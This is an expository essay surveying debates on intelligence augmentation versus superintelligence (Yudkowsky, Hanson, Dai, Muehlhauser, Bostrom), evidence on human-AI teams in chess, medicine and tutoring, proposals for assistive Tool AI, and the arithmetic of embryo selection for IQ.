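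Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only the visible part of thinking. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is far easier on a computer than on a typewriter. But if he overestimated the typewriter's share of a writer's effort tenfold, a change he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive. The rest of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with. Licklider's record of his own working hours suggested that mechanical tasks take up a large share of the work. But Yudkowsky's numbers were hypothetical and Licklider had studied only himself, so neither had properly measured that share.

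Yudkowsky had earlier compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of k further improvements, and k is less than 1, the total, counting the first, is 1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements. With k at 1.0006, it has no built-in limit. The time between improvements matters too. Neutrons trigger further fissions in a tiny fraction of a second, while Engelbart's staff had to design, build and learn each new tool.

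Yudkowsky imagined a team like Engelbart's becoming 50 percent more productive, which led to a further gain of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent. Together these gains would make the team about 1.67 times as productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), too little to compete with an outside world that had a thousand times as many brains. The team would also depend on that world for most of its progress. If it created only 1 percent of the technology it used, a 50 percent improvement in its own work would speed up its overall progress by half a percent.

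An AI that could do research might escape both limits. It could improve the thinking itself, and it could take over work that a software team has to leave to millions of engineers elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought this could make a short lead decisive. If computers were running researchers' minds at ten thousand times human speed, a group fifty minutes ahead of its rivals would have nearly an extra year to think.

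Hanson wasn't persuaded that AIs would be much better than teams of people at turning one lead into a bigger one. He pointed out that the pioneers of farming and industry had not eliminated everyone else, and he thought this was mainly because information leaks out. Competitors copy each other, adopt the same standards and buy each other's products. He was also surprised by Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had made people only about 10 percent more productive. Yudkowsky replied that he meant productivity at work that leads to still better tools, which most office work doesn't.

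Yudkowsky and Hanson have each turned out to be partly right. When Claude found the faster algorithm for 3SUM, it did the kind of creative work that Yudkowsky said a computer mouse couldn't help with. But so far no small team has pulled far ahead of everyone else. Several large companies compete to build the best models, learn from each other's work, and rely on outside suppliers for chips and electricity, which looks more like what Hanson described. If AI systems take over nearly all the work of building their successors, Engelbart's failure will be a much weaker guide to what to expect.

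### Who should build the first superintelligence?

Someone could agree with Yudkowsky's forecast and still want people to become smarter first. Yudkowsky was wary of waiting for that. He argued that working on safe AI in the meantime would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but that waiting could be fatal if AI was easier.

The computer engineer Wei Dai disagreed in 2011. He assumed that humanity would eventually want at least one superintelligence with good goals, since otherwise a hostile one would probably appear or civilisation would collapse. He argued that people need some minimum level of intelligence to build a superintelligence, and very likely a higher level to build a safe one, since it would be a strange coincidence if the two levels were the same. He thought humans were, at best, just barely smart enough to build a dangerous one.

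If so, the risk first rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. Three imaginary teams with invented numbers show how this works:

| Team | Chance of building a superintelligence | Chance that it is safe, if they build it | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 1% | 5% | about 1% |
| Brilliant | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Far beyond today's best | 99% | 80% | about 20% |

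The least able team is the safest because it almost certainly fails. Making its members brilliant would greatly increase the risk, while enhancing the brilliant team would cut the risk by three-quarters. Dai's argument therefore depends on where today's researchers are on this curve and how far enhancement could move them, neither of which he could measure.

Dai proposed using embryo selection or cloning to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, which he took to mean an IQ of 180 or more. Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant work on AI until the new geniuses had grown up. Dai also mentioned drugs, brain surgery and whole brain emulation. If the bell curve holds that far up, about one person in 20 million has an IQ of at least 180, or roughly 400 people alive today. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about hiring an existing genius, because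 there are so few and most are probably busy with something else.

He also argued that working on safe AI in the meantime could do harm. If dangerous AI is about as hard to achieve as enhancement, and safe AI is much harder, then researchers trying to build safe AI would take talent and money away from enhancement, and some of their discoveries could help others build dangerous AI. How much those discoveries would help depends on how much the two kinds of AI research overlap. A better learning algorithm would help everyone build more powerful systems, but a proof about how to keep a system's goals stable might not help anyone do so.

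One critic asked for evidence that people like von Neumann would be much better at making AI safe, not just at making AI. Dai replied that if even they couldn't build AI at an acceptable risk, they would probably notice and look for a less direct way, such as producing people who were smarter still. He assumed they would be at least as rational as the researchers of his own day. Another critic suggested that the easiest AI to build might be a harmless one that solved mathematical and engineering problems without having goals of its own. It could then help cure diseases and design the machinery for uploading. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM was useful in roughly this way, since it gave mathematicians something they could check and improve. But companies also build models that carry out long tasks by themselves, so a useful AI doesn't necessarily remain passive.

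Dai thought enhancement would also do less harm if it went wrong, because the people in charge of the future would at least have started out human and their values would probably still have some influence. Vinge had hoped to find that enhancement was clearly safer, but he did not. One of his early readers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself thought that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one with millions of years of deadly competition behind it. He worried more about sudden change than gradual change. Yudkowsky feared that a radically enhanced person might go insane, or might be clever enough to build a dangerous AI alone.

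Dai has the stronger argument for modest enhancement. People somewhat smarter than today's best would still need colleagues and live under laws, and others would have some idea of what they wanted. It's harder to judge who is right about minds far outside the human range. No such person has ever existed, so nothing since 2014 has tested either view.

Timing was a bigger problem for his plan. If a clinic had begun selecting embryos for intelligence the day Dai published his argument, the first children would have been about fourteen when Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The plan could work only if the world delayed AI for decades, and Dai offered no way to achieve that. Vinge had already argued that competition would defeat any such attempt, because a country that banned an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. And if the world did manage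 such a delay, ordinary researchers could also use those decades to work on safety.

Dai also cited the response to a document Justin Shovelain had recently circulated, which argued for enhancing people first. Most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed. This is an early count of opinion on the two routes, but nobody recorded how Shovelain chose his readers, so it doesn't show what any wider group believed.

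### Would smarter people also be wiser?

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, discussed five ways in which enhancing people might change the chances of getting a safe superintelligence. He called his thoughts quick sketches and said colleagues disagreed with some of them.

He first considered a version of Dai's argument, that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 might be able to build a safe superintelligence, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build a dangerous one through trial and error, given a few more decades and plenty of computing power. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought that people in the lower range could work out how to make AI safe in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing against anyone. If they failed, he expected the reason to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill,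 not IQ. But he wrote that building a dangerous AI is strictly easier than building a safe one, so in a race the researchers might not have 50 years.

Another possibility was to give the enhancement secretly to people working on safety, so that only they would speed up. Muehlhauser thought this would be awfully hard unless the method had some serious drawback, such as a 10 percent chance of causing cancer. Then perhaps only people devoted to making AI safe would be willing to use it. The most important new aid to thinking since then has been the AI assistant, which companies offer to almost anyone with an internet connection. AI assistants are tool augmentation, which is easier to distribute than a brain implant, but their wide availability supports his view that a valuable enhancement would spread.

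He also asked whether enhanced people would be wiser. If they were more rational, more of them might recognise the dangers of AI and act sensibly. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced that rationality keeps rising with IQ above about 140. He cited research by the psychologist Keith Stanovich showing that people with high IQs can still be irrational. He also knew too many brilliant people who would be happy with an AI that pursued some mathematical quantity of no value to anyone. But he took it as a good sign that atheism seemed to become more common above an IQ of 140. A reader pointed out that the study he cited compared the most eminent scientists with other scientists and had not measured IQ. Muehlhauser replied that he had other evidence but it would take hours to set out.

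This is weak evidence in both directions. Stanovich's work gives a reason not to treat IQ as a measure of good judgement, but it can't show how people with IQs of 180 would behave, because there are hardly any to study. Another reader reasonably argued that higher intelligence was unlikely to make anyone less rational. But if Dai was right that risk rises before it falls, people who became more capable without becoming wiser could still be more dangerous than before.

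Muehlhauser agreed that enhancement might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on powerful hardware and accumulated knowledge, but he expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome. AI development since 2014 has depended heavily on hardware and data, so there was room for such a shift. No one has enhanced AI researchers enough to find out whether it would happen.

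Muehlhauser was most worried about economic growth. A powerful enhancement would probably spread widely and speed up the economy and science. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that AI was more likely to be made safe if the world economy grew more slowly. He admitted that he had been delighted by a recent piece of economic news before remembering that, on his own theory, it was bad. One possible reason for the theory is that growth funds more computers and AI researchers, while the hardest safety problems may need a few people to think for a long time.

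Whether this should count against enhancement depends on how much enhancement would speed up safety research compared with AI. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 30 years away and making AI safe will take 40 years of research. If enhancement makes everyone twice as fast, these become 15 and 20 years. Dangerous AI still comes first, and governments have half as long to prepare for it. For safety to come first, the speedup in safety research must be more than 4/3 (40/30) of the speedup in AI. Smarter people would therefore have to improve more at safety research than at everything else that brings AI closer. Muehlhauser suspected that they wouldn't, but neither he nor his critics had a way to measure it. One reader who had once shared his worry about growth had come to think that nobody could tell whether growth was good or bad for the distant future.

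### Better builders for a more powerful machine

Nick Bostrom wanted human enhancement to come first, even though it would speed up the development of thinking machines. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he ranked the routes to superintelligence largely by how well the builders would understand what they were building.

Among the ways of building AI, he preferred a mathematical approach that starts from first principles. He compared researchers who take this approach to a student who works out the answers in an exam, and those who borrow parts of the brain's design to a student who copies from a classmate. Both might pass, but the one who copied may not know why the answers are right. He was also uneasy about methods that substitute enormous computing power for insight. His example was AIXI, a mathematical design that would be superintelligent if run on a computer more powerful than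 physics allows. He wrote that, as best anyone could tell, it would destroy the world.

The same concern helps to explain his preference for enhancing people first. More capable builders should understand more of what they are doing, and he also wanted better institutions, to make humanity collectively wiser. He still expected machines to overtake enhanced people, because the ultimate limits on information processing are far higher in machines than in even an enhanced biological cortex. That difference in limits is the most secure premise in the debate, and nothing since 2014 has weakened it. Engineers can add processors to a data centre and run them faster, while a brain has to fit inside a skull and work with slow neurons. But the difference is little help in predicting which route will be quicker at the start, and no help in judging which is safer.

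Bostrom and Muehlhauser agreed that enhancement would speed up AI but drew opposite conclusions. In the example above, Bostrom expected enhancement to improve safety by more than the extra third, though he gave no estimate. His case is more convincing if the gains go to people who decide how to build and control AI than if they mainly help companies race each other.

The AI that developers later built was much closer to the routes Bostrom liked least. They used artificial neural networks, which researchers had loosely modelled on the brain, and trained them with huge amounts of computing power. They understood the training process far better than they understood the resulting models. No generation of biologically enhanced scientists supervised them, so nobody has tried the order Bostrom recommended. He also wanted some of the best mathematicians of his generation to start work on the control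 problem at once, whichever route came first and however long superintelligence took to arrive.

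## Do people with machines still beat machines alone? 1997 to 2026

The smarter scientists whom Dai and Bostrom hoped for have not arrived, but many people already work with AI tools. This can produce superhuman results only while the person adds something. Once a machine does a job better alone, anyone who wants the best result will leave the person out. Licklider expected that to happen eventually but could not say when. Chess players have a lot of experience testing whether a person still helps, because their game gives a clear score and they have tried every combination of person and computer.

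### Chess with a computer partner

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. In *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, Friedel (2026), who was on Kasparov's team, remembers the defeat as traumatic. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second but had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov explained that because computers were good at what people were bad at, and vice versa, he wanted to see what they could do as partners.

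Garry Kasparov tried playing with computer help in León, Spain, in 1998, against Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC beside him running a chess program of his choice. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov found the match instructive, though a columnist in The Independent called it an "utterly futile exercise". He explained that the programs caught both men's tactical blunders, so he lost the advantage of making fewer of them. Six games are weak evidence, but his explanation is plausible because a tool that takes over part of a job most helps the person who was worse at that part.

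In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any computers and any human help. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was eliminated early, and several grandmasters entered with their own computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won with three ordinary PCs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games.

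The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They each analysed different candidate moves, then compared the results from several programs whose tendencies they knew well. They looked for positions where a program had stopped calculating too soon. In the decisive game, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of computer games before the event. At one point nearly every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead because they thought it would force their opponent to put his queen on a worse square.

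Kasparov concluded, on the limited evidence of one tournament, that a weak player with a computer and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a computer but a worse process.

### The human contribution fades

Two years later, the 2005 winners came 54th out of 112 in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the series. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half the entrants let their programs play unaided. One of these programs, Rybka running on 32 processors, came first with five wins and three draws. Five of the ten finalists played without human help, and none of the ten was a grandmaster.

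The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with almost as many by computers alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a newer chess program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best. But when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. The teams apparently found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it.

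By 2014 the human contribution was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between human-led teams and programs playing alone. The teams won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, which is 56 percent of the points. They were lucky to have White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. If the colours had been split evenly, the same success rates with each colour would have given them about 54 percent, a lead of only some 30 Elo points. A human-led team still won the tournament (Nickel 2014, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*).

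People helped by choosing openings, managing the clock and comparing different programs' evaluations. They also made mistakes that a program alone would not have made, such as entering the wrong command, and they sometimes trusted the programs too much. In one game, Erdogan Günes passed up a winning queen check because several programs rated it as a draw. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later, and one leading program took 80 minutes to rank the check first. Günes's opponent was running a different program, so he saw the danger while Günes was still thinking.

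Choosing which program to trust was once one of the most useful things a person could do, but software now does that too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system from Google's DeepMind that combines up to ten chess-playing AIs with different strategies. When one gets stuck, the system turns to another, and the combination plays better than DeepMind's strongest earlier program did alone.

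Correspondence chess is where people would be most likely to still add something, because players have days to think about a move and may use any program. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that neural-network programs had changed everything in about two years. He thought a person's main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where the benefit lies too far ahead for programs to detect. He tried this in the final, spent 37 moves provoking a single pawn advance, and drew.

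Players drew 126 of the 136 games in the next final. The other ten were wins, all because a former champion had died during the event (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In the current final, players had finished 54 percent of the games by August 2026 and drawn every one (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Draws don't prove that the players add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two players who both improve on their programs' advice would still draw. But if some finalists were better at this than others, they ought to win now and then, as Edwards used to.

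In chess, human partners therefore stopped improving machines' play perhaps ten to twenty years after a machine first defeated a world champion. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) puts that point at 2017 at the latest. Human help could stop being useful sooner in other fields.

### What 106 experiments found

Researchers have made the same comparison in many other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To combine results from different tests, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

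The teams did much better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 percent of unaided people. But the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone:

| Experiments | Teams compared with the better partner alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
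| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them. The last two rows are more reliable. Adding a person improved the results when the AI was worse than the person and hurt them when the AI was better. In over 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Having the AI explain its advice or state how confident it was made no significant difference.

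The comparison is hard for teams to win, because researchers learn which partner is better only after testing both, while an employer may have to choose in advance. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Almost all of the AI systems tested are now obsolete, so it is also a poor guide to 2026. That is no reason to hope that people will keep contributing, though. AI has improved far faster than people since 2023, so many tasks must have moved from the fourth row of the table to the fifth.

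### When it pays to overrule a machine

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

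Suppose Priya checks an AI's verdicts on 1,000 hotel reviews, of which 730 are right and 270 are wrong. Each review is either fake or genuine, so whenever she overrules the AI she either corrects an error or introduces one. If she overrules 60 wrong verdicts and 100 right ones, the score is 730 + 60 − 100 = 690. These counts are invented, but they match the 69 percent that people scored with advice in the experiment. To raise the score, Priya would have needed to be right in more than half of the 160 cases where she overruled the AI.

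So whether she helps depends on which of the AI's verdicts she overrules, not on her overall accuracy. She could be bad at spotting fakes in general and still help if she overruled only the few obviously absurd verdicts, while an expert could do harm if her mistakes fell on cases the AI had got right.

The count also shows what happens as the AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is then

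a + (1 − a)c − af

and the person helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af. Suppose Priya corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors and spoils only 5 percent of its right answers, which makes her a good checker. Her skill stays the same in every row below:

| AI's right answers out of 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Final score | Her effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 | 30 | 730 | +130 |
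| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 | +40 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 | −5 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 | −41 |

She stops improving the results once the AI is about 89 percent accurate. Above that, she spoils more right answers than she corrects errors, even though she is no worse at her job. In practice she might interfere less, but then she would also correct fewer errors, and if she never interfered the AI would be working alone. A person can keep helping a very accurate AI only if its remaining mistakes are easy for people to recognise.

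### Doctors and GPT-4

Medicine has some of the best recent experiments. In an early trial, doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and some of the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's AI model. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, little better than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

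One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with instructions designed for teamwork. The doctor and the model each analysed a case, then the model listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised the reasoning on both sides. The seventy doctors averaged 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 82 percent when they gave their own opinion before seeing the model's, and 85 percent when they saw the model's first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 percent.

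Better design therefore removed most of the gap between the teams and the model, which is good evidence that the earlier doctors had been using it badly. But the teams still didn't outperform the model alone. The remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors lowered the score by a few points or made no difference.

The details show both sides of the overruling problem. When doctors answered first and then saw the model's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. The doctors' answers also influenced the model's. In a sample of cases, the model's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's 48 percent of the time if the doctor had gone first, compared with 3 percent if the model had. The model's opinion is a weak check on the doctor's when it repeats the diagnoses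 the doctor has just entered.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone would probably soon do five clinical tasks better than doctors, or than AI under doctors' control: taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. According to Medical Economics, one of their reasons is that people, especially experts, often reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

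Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Almost all of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. A written case includes the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget to mention a symptom or describe it badly. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone had not reliably beaten doctors. Surgery and childbirth also still need a person to do the physical work. But most of the models in these studies are older and weaker than those available when the essay appeared, so the evidence probably understates what AI can do on written cases.

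### Mathematics in late 2026

In mathematics, AI can now make major discoveries with little or no human help, as Claude did with 3SUM. Alpöge still contributed to work on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, in November 2026, though mainly at the start.

Mathematicians have an advantage over Priya, because a proof either works or it doesn't. If they accept only arguments that survive a careful check, they will rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one. This lets them work with a machine that is better than they are without making its results worse. But it doesn't guarantee that they will be needed, since an AI model can write a proof in a formal language and software can check it. People still decide which problems are worth solving, and mathematicians can learn from the answers only if someone understands them.

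### Does the user become more capable?

Engelbart also hoped that people would become better thinkers as they learned to use new tools. Chess supports this hope, and Kasparov noted that computers let young players anywhere practise at home against a top-level opponent and study millions of past games. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken it twenty more times, and the youngest was twelve. These players earned their titles without a computer at the board, so the improvement was their own, but it was far too small for them to keep up with the machines. Friedel puts chess programs at about 3600 Elo, some 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached.

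Three randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026 had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone, and would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained most. Google makes the tutor, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

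The two American trials were less encouraging. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low reported on 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, mainly because students seldom used it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same university course. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

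The trials differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the work, which may have stopped students from using the tutor to avoid thinking. Whether professionals learn from AI may similarly depend on whether they still have to work without it. A chess player who studies with a program still has to play the next tournament alone, while a doctor who uses AI every day may never practise without it. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy had lost some of their skill. That also makes them worse at checking the AI, so in terms of the table above, c falls just as a has risen.

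### The case for building AI that assists people

Some writers think developers should aim for partnership anyway. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an economic case for this in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that workers replaced by machines lose their bargaining power, and with it their political influence. Wealth and power go to the machines' owners, and everyone else may be too weak to change the arrangement, which is the trap in the title. If machines instead make workers more capable, employers still need them, so the workers can claim a share of the gains.

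Brynjolfsson also thought that copying human abilities was unambitious. He asked readers to imagine that inventors in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their day. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but none of the goods and services invented since. He accepted some automation but thought that technologists, managers and governments favoured it too heavily. One reason he gave was that the United States taxes income from labour more than income from capital.

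In an essay from October 2026, the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan turn the idea into a research programme. They object to how people now hand AI agents a task, walk away and check the result later. They want agents that show their sources, assumptions and doubts while they work, so that a person can step in at any point. The agents would also need to respond quickly, because a person can't hold a conversation with an agent that takes twenty minutes to answer each question.

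They illustrate this with programming. AI models learned to program partly from public archives that record each step in developing a piece of software. Without those archives, developers might have trained models to produce finished programs in machine code, which people can't read, leaving programmers with no way to take part. Unger and Narayanan think law, medicine and much of science are in roughly that position today, because nobody has published comparable records of how the work gets done.

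The experiments offer Unger and Narayanan some support. Everett and colleagues got better results from the same model by changing how doctors worked with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, so researchers have hardly tried other ways of combining them. The finding that explanations made no significant difference is only weak evidence against Unger and Narayanan, who want people to take part before there is an answer, because those explanations came with a finished one.

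The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more worried about losing control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks people can manage systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls Tool AI. He expects Tool AI to deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science. He thinks governments should prohibit the full combination until people know how to build it safely.

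Tool AI is a broader category than tool augmentation. A chess program plays far better than anyone alive without human help, but it passes Aguirre's test because it can only play chess. The finding that people often make good machines perform worse therefore doesn't undermine his proposal. A laboratory could let a narrow system design proteins by itself and still be using a tool in his sense. The finding is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's argument, which requires workers to remain useful.

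### Competition and cost

The main objection to all three proposals is that somebody else will build the autonomous version. Aguirre himself says that companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing workers, and that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A company that builds only tools gives up the chance at that income without stopping others from pursuing it.

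Cost is another reason to use the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with GPT-4 spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. Based on those scores, a clinic that used only the model would have saved all of that time and lost no accuracy. Clinics can't do this yet because, according to epocrates, American insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and liability law is written for care that a human supervises. These rules already protect the human role in medicine, which suggests that governments could protect it in other fields. But such rules become harder to defend if patients do better without human supervision.

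Unger and Narayanan rely more on the market. They write that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. This hope is reasonable where teams of people and machines still do better than machines alone. It offers less protection once they don't, because a business that abandoned full automation over poor results could return to it when the results improved.

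Aguirre wants governments to remove the pressure by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI system. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three dangerous properties. The limits would need frequent tightening, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. They would also have to bind every country that could build AGI, and Aguirre admits that the political will is missing. If it comes in time, he expects it to come from people realising what companies are building.

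Competition is a weaker reply where nobody has agreed on the right answer. Every experiment described here graded people and machines against a standard set beforehand, such as winning the game or naming the disease, so none could measure the value of having a person decide what the standard should be. A patient may prefer a treatment that gives her fewer months to live but less pain, and a more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle that choice. An AI model could make the choice for her or persuade her to choose differently, and Aguirre fears that competition will lead people to hand over such decisions along with the rest of the work.

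## What genes, implants and drugs could deliver, 2014 to 2026

Unlike better tools, biological enhancement could improve the brain itself. The most advanced genetic method is embryo selection, whose potential effects Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They thought modest selection for intelligence would become feasible within five to ten years but would probably not have drastic effects on its own for half a century. Companies began selling it in 2025, slightly later than Shulman and Bostrom expected.

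### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Suppose a couple has ten IVF embryos and wants one child. A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score by counting the copies of each genetic variant and weighting them by the effects estimated in earlier studies. The couple picks the embryo with the highest score, and the gain is how much its expected IQ exceeds that of an embryo picked at random.

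The gain depends partly on how far the best embryo is above the average. The highest of ten numbers drawn at random from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For five numbers, it is 1.16.

However, the ten embryos are siblings, so their scores differ less than those of ten strangers, and the couple has a narrower range to choose from. On average, the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the standard deviation of siblings' scores is 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of that of strangers' scores.

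The score is also an imperfect guide to IQ. If its correlation with IQ is r, someone whose score is one standard deviation above average has an IQ that is, on average, r standard deviations above average. At 15 points per standard deviation, the expected gain is

(expected best of n draws) × r × 15 / √2

With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.4, this comes to 1.54 × 0.4 × 15 / 1.41, or about 6.5 points. Other combinations give these gains:

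| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 24.1 |

Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, but going from five embryos to ten adds just a third, because an extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others.

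### From a theoretical ceiling to a product

Shulman and Bostrom's best-known figure was a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. The formula gives the same answer only if the score's correlation with IQ is 0.71, so that the score explains half of the variation in IQ. No score came close to that in 2014, so the figure shows what selection might do with a nearly perfect score.

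In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated how much IQ could be gained by selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of the time. They tested one score on 919 young Greek men and found that it explained 4.3 percent of the variation in their cognitive ability, a correlation of about 0.21. They then paired real genomes at random, simulated the embryos each couple might have, and picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos and 2.5 when choosing from five.

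Scores have improved a great deal since then. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 service that included intelligence, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a critical opinion piece. A rival, Herasight, followed within weeks. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an industry survey whose author declares a conflict of interest, reports Herasight's estimate that selecting among five embryos would gain six points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports Nucleus's figures for a new score the company announced in September 2026.

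| Estimate | Embryos | Correlation behind it | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 10 | 0.71 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 10 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 5 | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| Herasight, 2025 | 5 | about 0.5 | 6 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 10 | 0.44 | 7 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 5 | 0.44 | 5 |

The 14 IQ points that Nucleus advertised are the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't select get an average embryo, so choosing the best one gains them only half as much. Nucleus says its score explains 19 percent of the variation in ability between siblings, which is a correlation of 0.44. For that correlation, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points from ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is sound.

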